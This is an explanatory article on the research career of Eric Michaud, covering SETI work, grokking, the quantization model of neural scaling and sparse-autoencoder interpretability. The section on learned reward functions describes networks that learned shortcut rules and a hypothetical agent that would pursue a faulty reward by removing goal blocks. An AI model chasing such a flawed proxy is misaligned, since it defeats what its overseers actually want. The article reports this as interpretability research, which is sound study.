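# Eric J. Michaud: research career from UC Berkeley to Max Tegmark's group at MIT and after

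## Who is Eric Michaud, and how did he get from Berkeley to MIT?

Eric J. Michaud is a researcher who studies what artificial neural networks learn and how to break their internal computation into parts. According to his January 2026 curriculum vitae, he studied mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2017 to 2021, then did a doctorate in physics under Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), finishing in 2025. He is best known for the quantization model of neural scaling, a 2023 proposal that networks improve smoothly with size because they acquire many small skills one by one. On his personal website, he calls it his "most recognizable work". By April 2026 he was at the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, which he lists as his affiliation on *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a paper he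 co-wrote with Simon, Kunin and others.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies and adds them and applies a simple nonlinear function, and other numbers come out at the end. Most of the network's parameters are the multipliers, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values and a set of examples. A program computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are, and then the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

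A language model goes through the same procedure with text. It reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss measures how badly it predicts the next one. Some predictions need only grammar, while others need a fact. In a 2023 interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud gave the example of a sentence that stops just before the name of the US president in 2020.

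Michaud's first research was in radio astronomy, and he moved gradually into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Anyone with access to a network can record every parameter and intermediate number in it. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity, since the parts interact in too many ways to follow.

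### Radio telescopes and the far side of the Moon

Michaud earned a BA in mathematics from Berkeley, with highest honours and a minor in computer science. In the summer of 2018, after his first year, he interned at the Berkeley SETI Research Center, where astronomers search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and he continued the collaboration on and off in 2019. He wrote networking software for the computers of Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search, at MeerKAT, an array of 64 radio dishes in South Africa. The plan there was to search a million stars, a thousand times the number of targets in any earlier search, according to Isidro (2018), in *New partnership between SKA precursor telescope MeerKAT & SETI programme Breakthrough Listen*.

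The search runs alongside other astronomers' observations, as Breakthrough Listen's *Scaling Up the Search with MeerKAT* describes, and does not steer the telescope. Its computers therefore need constant updates on what the telescope is doing. UC Berkeley SETI's public code for this job, *meerkat-backend-interface*, collects the current target, the stage of the observation, the antennas in use and the network addresses where the raw antenna data arrive.

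Michaud then worked on a more speculative idea, conducting SETI observations from behind the Moon. He presented it at the International Astronautical Congress in Washington in October 2019, and it became a white paper for the US National Academy of Sciences' survey of planetary science and astrobiology, *Lunar Opportunities for SETI* (Michaud, Siemion and colleagues, 2020). SETI astronomers find it harder than most radio astronomers to recognise and discard human interference, because a narrow-band signal from a satellite may look just like the signal they hope to find. The Moon blocks such interference. In the 1970s, a NASA spacecraft in lunar orbit recorded terrestrial radio noise falling by a factor of ten to a thousand as it passed behind the Moon. In simulations for the crater Daedalus, which is almost exactly opposite the Earth, satellite interference was seven to ten orders of magnitude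 weaker.

A telescope on the surface would have the best shielding and firm ground for a large dish, but it would need batteries to last a night of about 14 days and a satellite to relay its data to Earth. An orbiter avoids both problems and the risk of a landing, but it gets less shielding, and the Moon's uneven gravity makes most low orbits unstable. One small satellite from the Apollo 16 mission crashed after 35 days. Michaud and colleagues argued that either option was feasible within a decade, without choosing between them. They also argued that the cheap launches filling Earth's orbit with transmitters put a small lunar mission within reach.

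No dedicated telescope has followed yet, but *First Lunar Farside SETI Observations for Periodic Signals* (April 2026) is the first SETI study to use radio data from the farside, collected by China's Chang'E-4 mission. In their white paper, Michaud and his co-authors urged governments to protect the farside, but they also expected transmitters near the Moon to remain few, which now seems less likely. Ashe and colleagues simulated stray emission from future lunar orbiters, landers and surface equipment and found that it could erode the farside's radio quiet over the next few years, a result that *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* (2026) draws on.

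He enjoyed the field, but said in the 2023 interview that you could "spend your whole life searching and never find anything". In the summer of 2019 he had also tried computational physics as an intern in the Computational Engineering Division of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. There he simulated a physical system on the laboratory's computer clusters and searched through possible experimental settings for notable behaviour.

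### Cause and effect inside a small network

His first published work on neural networks was a collaboration with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, then at Tufts University. In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) wanted a measure of how strongly one layer of a network affects the next, regardless of the data the network receives. They reasoned that a network's ability to generalise, or succeed on examples outside its training set, must come from its own structure.

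Their measure, effective information, works like a controlled experiment. The experimenter disconnects a layer from its normal input, sets its nodes to random, independent states, with every state equally likely, and records the next layer. Effective information is the mutual information between the two layers, or how many bits the state of one reveals about the state of the other. With ordinary data, two nodes may vary together only because of correlations in the data, but when the input is independent noise, any dependence between the layers has to come from the connections.

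When a node squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, as many nodes in older networks do, the effective information of a single connection into it peaks at an intermediate weight. If the weight is close to zero, the noise hardly gets through. If the weight is very large, almost every disturbance pushes the output to one extreme, and again little gets through. The largest weights in a network therefore need not be the most influential.

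When several connections meet at one node, they interfere, because an observer cannot tell from the output which input changed. Marrow and colleagues therefore expressed effective information as sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection would transmit by itself, and degeneracy is the information lost when they overlap. This let them plot each layer as a point on these two axes and follow its path during training.

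They trained networks on two standard tasks: classifying irises into three species using four measurements, and recognising handwritten digits. Effective information changed most while the loss was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. Hidden and output layers often gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The layers came to differ more on these two measures in the digit network than in the iris network. When the researchers added superfluous layers, the values for those layers barely changed.

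The authors suggested that this separation of layers may help a network generalise, but their experiments are too small to settle it. The measurement takes so much computation that they shrank the digit images to 5 by 5 pixels, kept only the digits 0 to 4 and used hidden layers of six nodes, with three runs per task. The two tasks also differed in network size and training time, as well as in difficulty. The paper does offer a way to watch structure form during training, a subject that continued to interest Michaud.

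### "Understanding Learned Reward Functions"

In the summer of 2020 Michaud was a research intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. CHAI works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Michaud had read Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in his first year at university and knew about the problem, but he describes the internship as his introduction to the people who work on it. He worked there with Adam Gleave, according to Gleave's page. Gleave later founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI. The resulting paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, written by the two of them and Russell, appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December.

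Its subject comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent, such as a game-playing program, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function computes this number. A programmer can write one for a video game, such as one point for every brick broken, but nobody knows how to write one for driving a car well. Researchers can instead train a network, called a learned reward function, to supply the reward, using people's demonstrations or their choices between two samples of behaviour.

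Learning a reward from human behavior can go wrong in a way that is hard to notice. For example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever a human driver brakes. A network trained on this data may learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light didn't cause the driver to brake. The agent would then train on the wrong goal.

If a trained agent behaves badly, someone watching it cannot tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent failed to learn. Michaud, Gleave and Russell also expected goals to be easier to understand than the policies for reaching them. They borrowed an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns but knows the car will end up at the airport. As agents become more capable, their policies may grow very complicated, while human goals stay about as complicated as they are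 now. Comparing the learned reward with the true one using EPIC, a distance measure Gleave helped devise, is of little use outside the laboratory, because people resort to learned rewards when they have no true one to compare.

So the three examined the network with saliency maps, which show which parts of an input matter to a network's output. The simplest kind uses the same calculus as training, but applies it to the pixels instead of the parameters to calculate how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For larger images, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They used the maps to form hypotheses about what the network computes, then tested each hypothesis on inputs they made by hand to distinguish it from competing ones.

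They made the reward functions easier to learn by training each network directly on the correct rewards, in situations that a skilled agent had produced, without the noise and bias of human feedback. The first test was a gridworld, an 11-by-11 image in which an agent moves towards a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 for covering the block and otherwise 0. The reward function received one image from before each move and one from after. To apply the true rule, it would need to find the goal in the first image, then check whether the agent covers it in the second.

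The saliency map was bright almost only in the second image. Michaud and his coauthors guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule: output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. This rule never fails in training, because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. They then tested the network on inputs that never appeared in training. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1, even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. When there were two goals and the agent stood on one of them, it gave about 0. When there were many goals, it gave a negative number.

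In the next experiment, Michaud and his coauthors trained agents with this faulty reward in a world that always had two goals. The agents did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The reward values were badly wrong, about 0 for success and slightly below 0 otherwise, but success still scored higher than failure, which was enough for training. Michaud and his coauthors also imagined a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks when touched. An agent with this reward would head for the object and earn no true reward. They did not build that world, but the deleted-goal test makes this failure plausible.

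Two Atari games gave a similar picture. In Breakout the reward function depended mostly on the position of the ball, which is sensible. In Seaquest it depended on the score display. The difference came down to timing: Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment it pays the reward, Breakout one step later, so only in Seaquest could the network read off the answer. When the authors removed the display, the Seaquest reward became very noisy. Yet agents trained on it still earned 540 points, against 712 with the display in place. (Agents trained on the true reward lost more, falling from 1,746 to 934.)

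These results made Michaud and his coauthors doubt that existing tools suit reward functions. A saliency map treats every change in the output as equally important. That is reasonable for most networks, but a reward matters only through the behaviour it produces. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes changes the policy, even though the numbers barely change. A family of larger alterations, known as potential shaping, also leaves the best policy the same. These alterations add a bonus for moving to states with a higher "potential" and an equal penalty for moving back, adjusted for how much the agent discounts the future. Saliency maps flag all these harmless changes as readily as a real error. Michaud and his coauthors also warned that engineers might take false comfort from a clean-looking map,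 which does not guarantee a sound reward.

Jenner and Gleave (2022) took up the first problem at CHAI in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Before visualizing a reward, they searched among all the rewards equivalent to it under potential shaping for the simplest one, for example the one with the most values near zero. In gridworlds where they had disguised a simple reward by hand, the method recovered something close to the original. But rewards that networks had learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations in the gridworlds stayed hard to read even after being simplified. Jenner and Gleave inferred that those networks had learned more than a disguised version of the right reward. This supports the suspicion about learned rewards raised in the CHAI paper and leaves the auditing problem mostly unsolved.

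### Tegmark's group at MIT

Michaud graduated in 2021 and began a doctorate in physics at MIT the same year. His supervisor was Tegmark, whose writing he had read as a first-year student. He also lists a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation in his CV, without giving a year.

Although Michaud did this work in a physics department, it suited the Tegmark AI Safety Group, which describes its main focus as mechanistic interpretability. This means finding out how a trained network produces intelligent behavior, preferably by an automatic method. On a web page from Michaud's time as a doctoral student, the group ranks its aims by ambition. The most modest is to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, and the next is to make it more trustworthy. The most ambitious is to guarantee that it is trustworthy, by extracting the knowledge and algorithms a network has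 learned and rebuilding them in a form that allows mathematical proofs. The group is also interested in game theory as a way to design incentives for people and companies to use AI for the common good.

The CHAI paper fell well short of even the first of these aims. It contained only a map of the pixels that mattered and a guess at the rule behind them. At MIT, Michaud began studying how a network comes to learn one rule instead of another, at first with Ziming Liu, a fellow doctoral student in the group.

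## What did he and Ziming Liu find out about how networks learn?

Ziming Liu was Michaud's main collaborator at MIT. In 2022 they wrote two papers, with Tegmark and others, on grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. In 2023 they proposed the quantization model, and in 2025 they revised part of it. Michaud was first author of the 2023 paper, and Liu was first author of the others. Each time they used an approach common in physics, replacing a network's many parameters with a few quantities and then checking whether this simpler description predicted what real networks did.

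### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first described grokking in early 2022. They trained small networks on arithmetic, using some of the possible sums for training and holding back the rest. A network soon got every training sum right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, it began to get those right too.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues looked for a change inside the network that accompanies this late success. A network that adds numbers first converts each number into an embedding, a list of values that training can adjust. The embeddings start out random, so they don't reflect that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The simplified network that the team studied most adds the two numbers' embeddings together, and its decoder turns the total into an answer.

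If the network has learned from training that 6 + 8 makes 14, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder has to answer 14 for 5 + 9 as well, even if that sum never appeared in training. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. If all the numbers lie at equal steps along a line, every such parallelogram exists and the network can do every sum. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, the numbers lie on a circle instead. When Michaud, Liu and their coauthors trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo 53, a circle appeared in its embeddings just as it reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums.

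This picture also explains why grokking needs a minimum amount of data. Two training sums with the same answer push four embeddings towards a parallelogram, but with too few sums, many different arrangements satisfy the constraints. For the numbers 0 to 9, Michaud, Liu and their colleagues calculated that a single straight line becomes the likely outcome once training includes about 40% of the sums. Real networks changed sharply at about the same point. The theory was less exact about how long learning would take, correctly predicting only that more data would shorten the delay.

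Michaud, Liu and their coauthors also varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Depending on the settings, a network learned promptly, grokked, memorized its training examples for good, or failed even to memorize them. Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to prompt learning and those that led to permanent memorization, so they suspected it was a symptom of badly chosen settings.

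In *Omnigrok* (2022, presented at ICLR 2023), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tried to explain the delay by the size of the network's weights. They measured size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained the network as well as they could with the norm fixed at each of several values, and recorded its loss on training and test examples. Plotted against the norm, the training loss formed an L, falling to near zero and staying there, while the test loss formed a U, falling and then rising again.

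A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly and still be far from a solution that works on new ones. By then the training loss has almost no effect on the weights, and only weight decay still changes them. Weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially, so falling from the starting norm w₀ to a good norm w_c takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, where γ is the decay strength. Halving the decay should therefore double the delay, and in a transformer learning modular addition, this relation held over roughly a hundredfold range.

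If the explanation was right, Michaud and Liu should have been able to switch grokking on and off. To switch it on, they trained a network on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000 and enlarged its starting weights. The network fitted those digits quickly but improved on new ones much later. They got weaker versions of the effect with film reviews and molecules. To switch it off, they shrank the starting weights of a modular-addition transformer to 80% of their usual size and held the weights' norm at that level during training. Accuracy on training and test sums then rose almost together.

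Other researchers accepted some of this. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) called the mechanism plausible but found it too strict to require that good solutions lie on a sphere of one particular radius. Several groups reported grokking without weight decay, even with the norm rising. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues found that networks trained freely on modular addition grokked at almost the same norm, provided the task and the weight decay stayed the same. When they held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still grokked, but at different times. Each increase of a tenth of the usual norm roughly doubled the wait. So *Omnigrok* was right that weight size affects the timing, at least in networks like these, but no particular size is necessary. The effect also changes in networks with layer normalization, a common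 component that makes the output less dependent on the overall size of the weights.

### The quantization model

A network that groks learns one task abruptly, whereas language models improve smoothly on average. Each tenfold increase in parameters, data or training steps cuts their average loss by about the same percentage, a power-law relationship called a neural scaling law. Yet larger models sometimes seem to acquire a particular ability, such as arithmetic, all at once.

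In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark (2023) tried to explain why networks improve smoothly overall as they scale, while some abilities appear suddenly. In a talk with the same title, Michaud (2023) put the basic question as "how does scaling change what neural networks learn?" An earlier theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan treated learning as approximating a smooth function, with the speed of improvement depending on how many dimensions the data have. Michaud and his co-authors proposed instead that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and that the smooth curve is an average over many small jumps.

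They called these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. One quantum might be a fact, another a method for adding numbers. The model rests on three conjectures:

- A network either has a quantum or does not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
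- The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law.

To derive a scaling law, rank the quanta from most to least used. Let p_k be the use frequency of quantum number k, the share of tokens on which it helps. By the third conjecture,

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. If α is 0.5, for example, the hundredth quantum helps a thousandth as often as the first.

Now assume that each token depends on just one quantum. The network's loss on a token is a if it has the right quantum and a higher value, b, if it does not. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that depend on a quantum it lacks. That share is the sum of p_k over every k above n. For large n, an integral approximates the sum, and the integral of k^−(α+1) from n upwards is n^−α/α. The average loss is therefore

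L(n) = L∞ + C·n^−α

Here L∞ equals a, the loss that remains no matter how many quanta the network learns, and C is a constant. The other term, C·n^−α, is the reducible loss.

If every quantum needs equally many parameters, the number of quanta a network can learn, n, grows in proportion to its number of parameters, N, so the reducible loss falls as N^−α. With α = 0.5, a network with ten times the parameters can learn ten times the quanta, and its reducible loss is 10^−0.5, or about 32%, of the smaller network's.

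Adding data lowers the loss more slowly than adding parameters does, because rare quanta seldom appear in the data. Suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. In a dataset of D examples, quantum k appears about D·p_k times, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D·p_k equals τ. Its rank, n, is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, the loss falls as D^(−1/3), so ten times the data gives only 4.6 times the quanta and reduces the reducible loss to about 46% of its earlier value. Michaud and his coauthors derived the same exponent for training steps, assuming that a quantum half as common takes twice as long to learn.

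Michaud and his co-authors named Marcus Hutter's 2021 paper *Learning Curve Theory* as arguably the closest precursor to their work. Hutter also described a network that learns discrete features, each as soon as it appears once in the data, and showed that features with power-law frequencies produce a power law in the average loss. Hutter's curve varies a lot from one dataset to another, whereas requiring many examples before a feature is learned makes the curve steadier. Michaud and his co-authors extended the argument to parameters and looked for quanta in real language models.

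### Looking for quanta

They began with artificial data designed to have the right structure. In a sparse parity task, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, without being given those positions. They combined 500 such tasks, each with its own three positions out of 100, and added a label to every string indicating which task applied. They made some tasks much more common than others, following a power law with α = 0.4.

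On each task the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped, usually earlier for the common tasks. The average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly, as a power law. The theory predicted the exponents less accurately. For training steps it predicted 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because rare tasks did not take as long to learn as expected. A task ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long, rather than ten. The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve. It is not evidence that language has the same structure, because the researchers built the separate skills into the data.

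To study language, they used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the same text. They measured each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss on some tokens fell suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a token "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on many. The hypothesis is therefore still consistent with the smooth curves, but the simplest version of the derivation, with one quantum per token, does not describe most of language.

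If the hypothesis is right, we could understand a network by listing its quanta, and Michaud, Liu and their coauthors made a first attempt at such a list. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with more than 90% confidence, excluding those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. They then computed the gradient of the loss for each token. Predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by gradient similarity, typically into 400 clusters.

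Many of the clusters made sense. One contained various numbers, each of which continued a sequence. Another contained line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Most clusters involved a single repeated token, but there was usually a consistent reason to predict it. Michaud and Liu also compared the sizes of the clusters with the use frequencies they expected. From the way the average loss fell across the Pythia models, they inferred that frequency should decline with rank with an exponent of about −1.08. The clusters gave −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the parity tasks, where they knew the true exponent was −1.4, it returned about −1.1. With an error that large, the agreement is only weak evidence for the third conjecture.

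Line breaking turned out to be a real skill with a complex mechanism. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, mentions Michaud's cluster and examines line breaking in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To break a line correctly, the model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a twisting curve in its internal activity, and that six dimensions capture almost all of the curve's shape. Some attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, compare the count with the usual line width to estimate the space left. The model then combines that estimate with the length of the word it is about to predict. When the researchers replaced the count with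 a different one, the model's line breaks changed accordingly.

These results support the idea that a gradient cluster can correspond to something real inside a model. They fit less well with Michaud and his co-authors' definition of a quantum as an "indivisible computational module", because many attention heads build the curve together, and counting, comparing and deciding are separate steps. A skill that looks like one unit may have several parts that the model could perhaps learn separately.

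### Objections and revisions

Michaud and his colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns is discrete. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the sudden abilities of large models are often an artefact of how researchers score them. If a test gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, a model that gets steadily better at each digit will seem to learn addition suddenly. That doesn't explain the sharpest Pythia curves, which show the loss itself, because the loss registers partial improvement. But Michaud and his co-authors granted that gradual improvement seems typical of language models, and that a smooth process might explain it more simply than many hidden jumps.

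The sharp drops could also be accidents of a particular training run. Michaud and his coauthors had only one run for each model size. With another seed, the number that determines the random starting weights, the drop might occur at a different size, and the average over many seeds might be smooth. They acknowledged this and suggested repeating the runs as a test. If the drops did move, each network might still learn the skill in one step, but it would be harder to maintain that all networks learn their quanta in the same order.

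A more specific problem is that the model's predicted exponents don't match the measured ones well. DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla language models originally estimated exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for data, which is closer than the rival prediction that the two exponents are equal. Other researchers then refitted the same data and obtained about 0.35 and 0.37. The model now predicts about 0.26 for the exponent measured at 0.37, so the rival prediction fits much better.

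In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time depended only on frequency, the rare task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. They called this the Domino effect.

They traced it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. The simplest rule makes each change proportional to the gradient, so a rare skill, which contributes a small gradient, improves slowly from the start. Adam, which most researchers use, adjusts for the size of the gradient. In an extreme version of Adam, only the sign of each gradient matters. While the network is still learning a common skill, that skill determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has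 learned that skill, the skill's gradient vanishes, and the next skill can improve at full speed.

In the idealized case, every skill takes the same time to learn and the network learns them strictly in turn. The number of skills then grows in proportion to training steps, as it does with parameters, so the exponents for steps and parameters both equal α. Large language models usually see each piece of text only once, so more data also means more steps, and the result fits the refitted Chinchilla numbers. But the idealized case assumes that each skill is far rarer than the one before, which is untrue of neighbouring skills on a power law. When Michaud and Liu returned to the 500 parity tasks, the best versions of Adam mostly gave step exponents between the old prediction and the new one. They did not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

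This revision keeps the quanta and changes only the assumption about how fast networks learn them. The quanta hypothesis itself is harder to test. In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud admitted that no clean experiment could falsify it and proposed a less demanding version, the "weak quanta hypothesis". For example, a sudden drop in a per-token curve counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many, so neither can contradict the hypothesis unless the quanta can be identified independently.

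Michaud also cites two rival explanations from 2026. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, in which each step goes from one point to a connected one. The loss followed scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. This challenges the common assumption that a power law in the loss has to come from a power law in the data. The quantization model makes its own version of that assumption. The experiment doesn't show which explanation applies to ordinary text.

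In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured directly from text how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. From these two measurements alone, with no adjustable parameters, they calculated how the loss should fall with more data. Their predictions closely matched the results from models they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Michaud and his co-authors, by contrast, had to infer α for language from the scaling curve they wanted to explain. They also tried to measure it independently from the sizes of the clusters, but that measurement was too imprecise to be conclusive.

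## What did he contribute to research on the inside of language models?

Michaud's gradient clusters grouped predictions that seemed to rely on the same part of a network, but they didn't show how that part worked. In 2024 he co-wrote five papers that examined the inside of networks more closely. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller, then at Northeastern University, and Joshua Engels and Anish Mudide, at MIT, led most of them. Four of the five papers depend on a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

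### How a sparse autoencoder works

The neuron, which holds a single number, is the obvious unit to study in a network, but many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. To do this, it would have to store each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons, and let the patterns overlap slightly.

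A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes x, the list of numbers that a model produces at one layer for one token, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is the direction of one feature and stays the same for every token. Each f measures how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers, so it could copy x easily if it used them all. To prevent this, training minimises

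(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets the price of each active feature. A count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient, so many autoencoders penalise the total strength of the active features instead. Others keep only a fixed number of the strongest. Afterwards, researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and work out what it represents.

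This lets researchers find concepts nobody thought to look for. But training optimizes only for accurate and sparse reconstruction, so the features are not necessarily the units the model computes with.

### Feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders to find the causes of particular behaviours in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The paper does not list each author's contribution. It became an oral presentation at ICLR in 2025.

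One behaviour the team studied was the model's choice between "is" and "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers". They measured its preference as the difference between the log probabilities of the two verbs, then estimated how much this preference would change if a single feature took its value from the other sentence. Testing every feature separately would take too many runs of the model, so they estimated many effects at once by multiplying the change in each feature's value by the gradient of the preference with respect to that feature. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the two values made the estimates more accurate in the early layers. The features with large effects, and the strongest links between them, form the feature circuit.

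To check a circuit, the team replaced everything outside it with average values. On sentences that test subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 parts preserved most of the model's performance, while preserving half took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because some parts of a feature circuit are error terms, which hold what an autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one point in the model. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activity severely damaged performance.

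The team also labelled a smaller circuit by hand, for sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features in the circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the clause that separates it from its verb. Attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features make the matching verb form more likely. This is a plausible algorithm, but the 86-part circuit accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

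Marks, Michaud and their coauthors then tried to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. Michaud had seen this problem at CHAI, where a reward function learned a rule that never failed in training. This classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

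The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. The researchers read texts that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the job, such as a feature for female-related words in biographies of women. Deleting these 55 raised accuracy to 88.5%. Then retraining the classifier's final step on the same biased biographies raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%). The repair needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. It did require a person to recognise the unwanted features, which is probably easier for gender than for a subtler fault, and the team tried it on only one task and one very small model.

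The last part of the paper used Michaud's clustering method to choose which behaviours to study. Marks and colleagues scaled up the gradient version tenfold by compressing the gradients, and also tried clustering tokens by the model's activity or by the effects of its features. A program then searched for a circuit for each cluster, producing thousands of circuits with almost no human input. The researchers examined only some of them closely and called evaluating the rest an open problem.

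Some of the circuits also suggest that a single gradient cluster may contain several quanta, if quanta exist. One cluster contained numbers that continue a sequence. Its circuit combined general features for counting upwards with narrow ones that recognise a repeated pattern around a particular number, such as 3, even though the cluster looked like a single skill. In another cluster, the model had two separate ways to predict the word "to".

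### Days of the week on a circle

Many researchers assumed that a model represents each feature along a single line. Tegmark's graduate student Engels led a 2024 paper with Michaud and others, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, that questioned this. Michaud and Liu had already seen circular representations in small networks trained only on modular addition, and the team looked for them in models trained on ordinary text.

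They first needed a way to tell a truly two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side. In their definition, a feature assigns a point in space to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
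- a and b are never active at the same time. This might hold for dog breeds, if each breed had its own coordinate.

If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate constrains the other. At the rightmost point, for example, the height must be zero. Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the team measured how closely each feature met them.

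A sparse autoencoder can reveal a circle through a group of features rather than a single one. Two features, one for each axis, could describe every point on the circle, but both would be active almost all the time. Training penalizes active features, which favors learning many features that each cover a small part of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped features that point in similar directions, reconstructed the model's activity from one group at a time, and plotted the result. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The groups that produced GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

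To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them calendar problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the 144 month problems and 29 of the 49 weekday problems, and Mistral 7B solved 125 and 31, respectively. Both models failed when the same kind of sum was written as plain modular arithmetic. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 10 month problems and 8 weekday problems, so a model can represent a quantity this way without being able to calculate with it.

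The researchers then changed the activity inside Mistral and Llama. At the word "Monday", for example, they moved it to the point on the circle for another day and set the rest of the activity at that word to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity at that word with activity from a problem about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Mistral also placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

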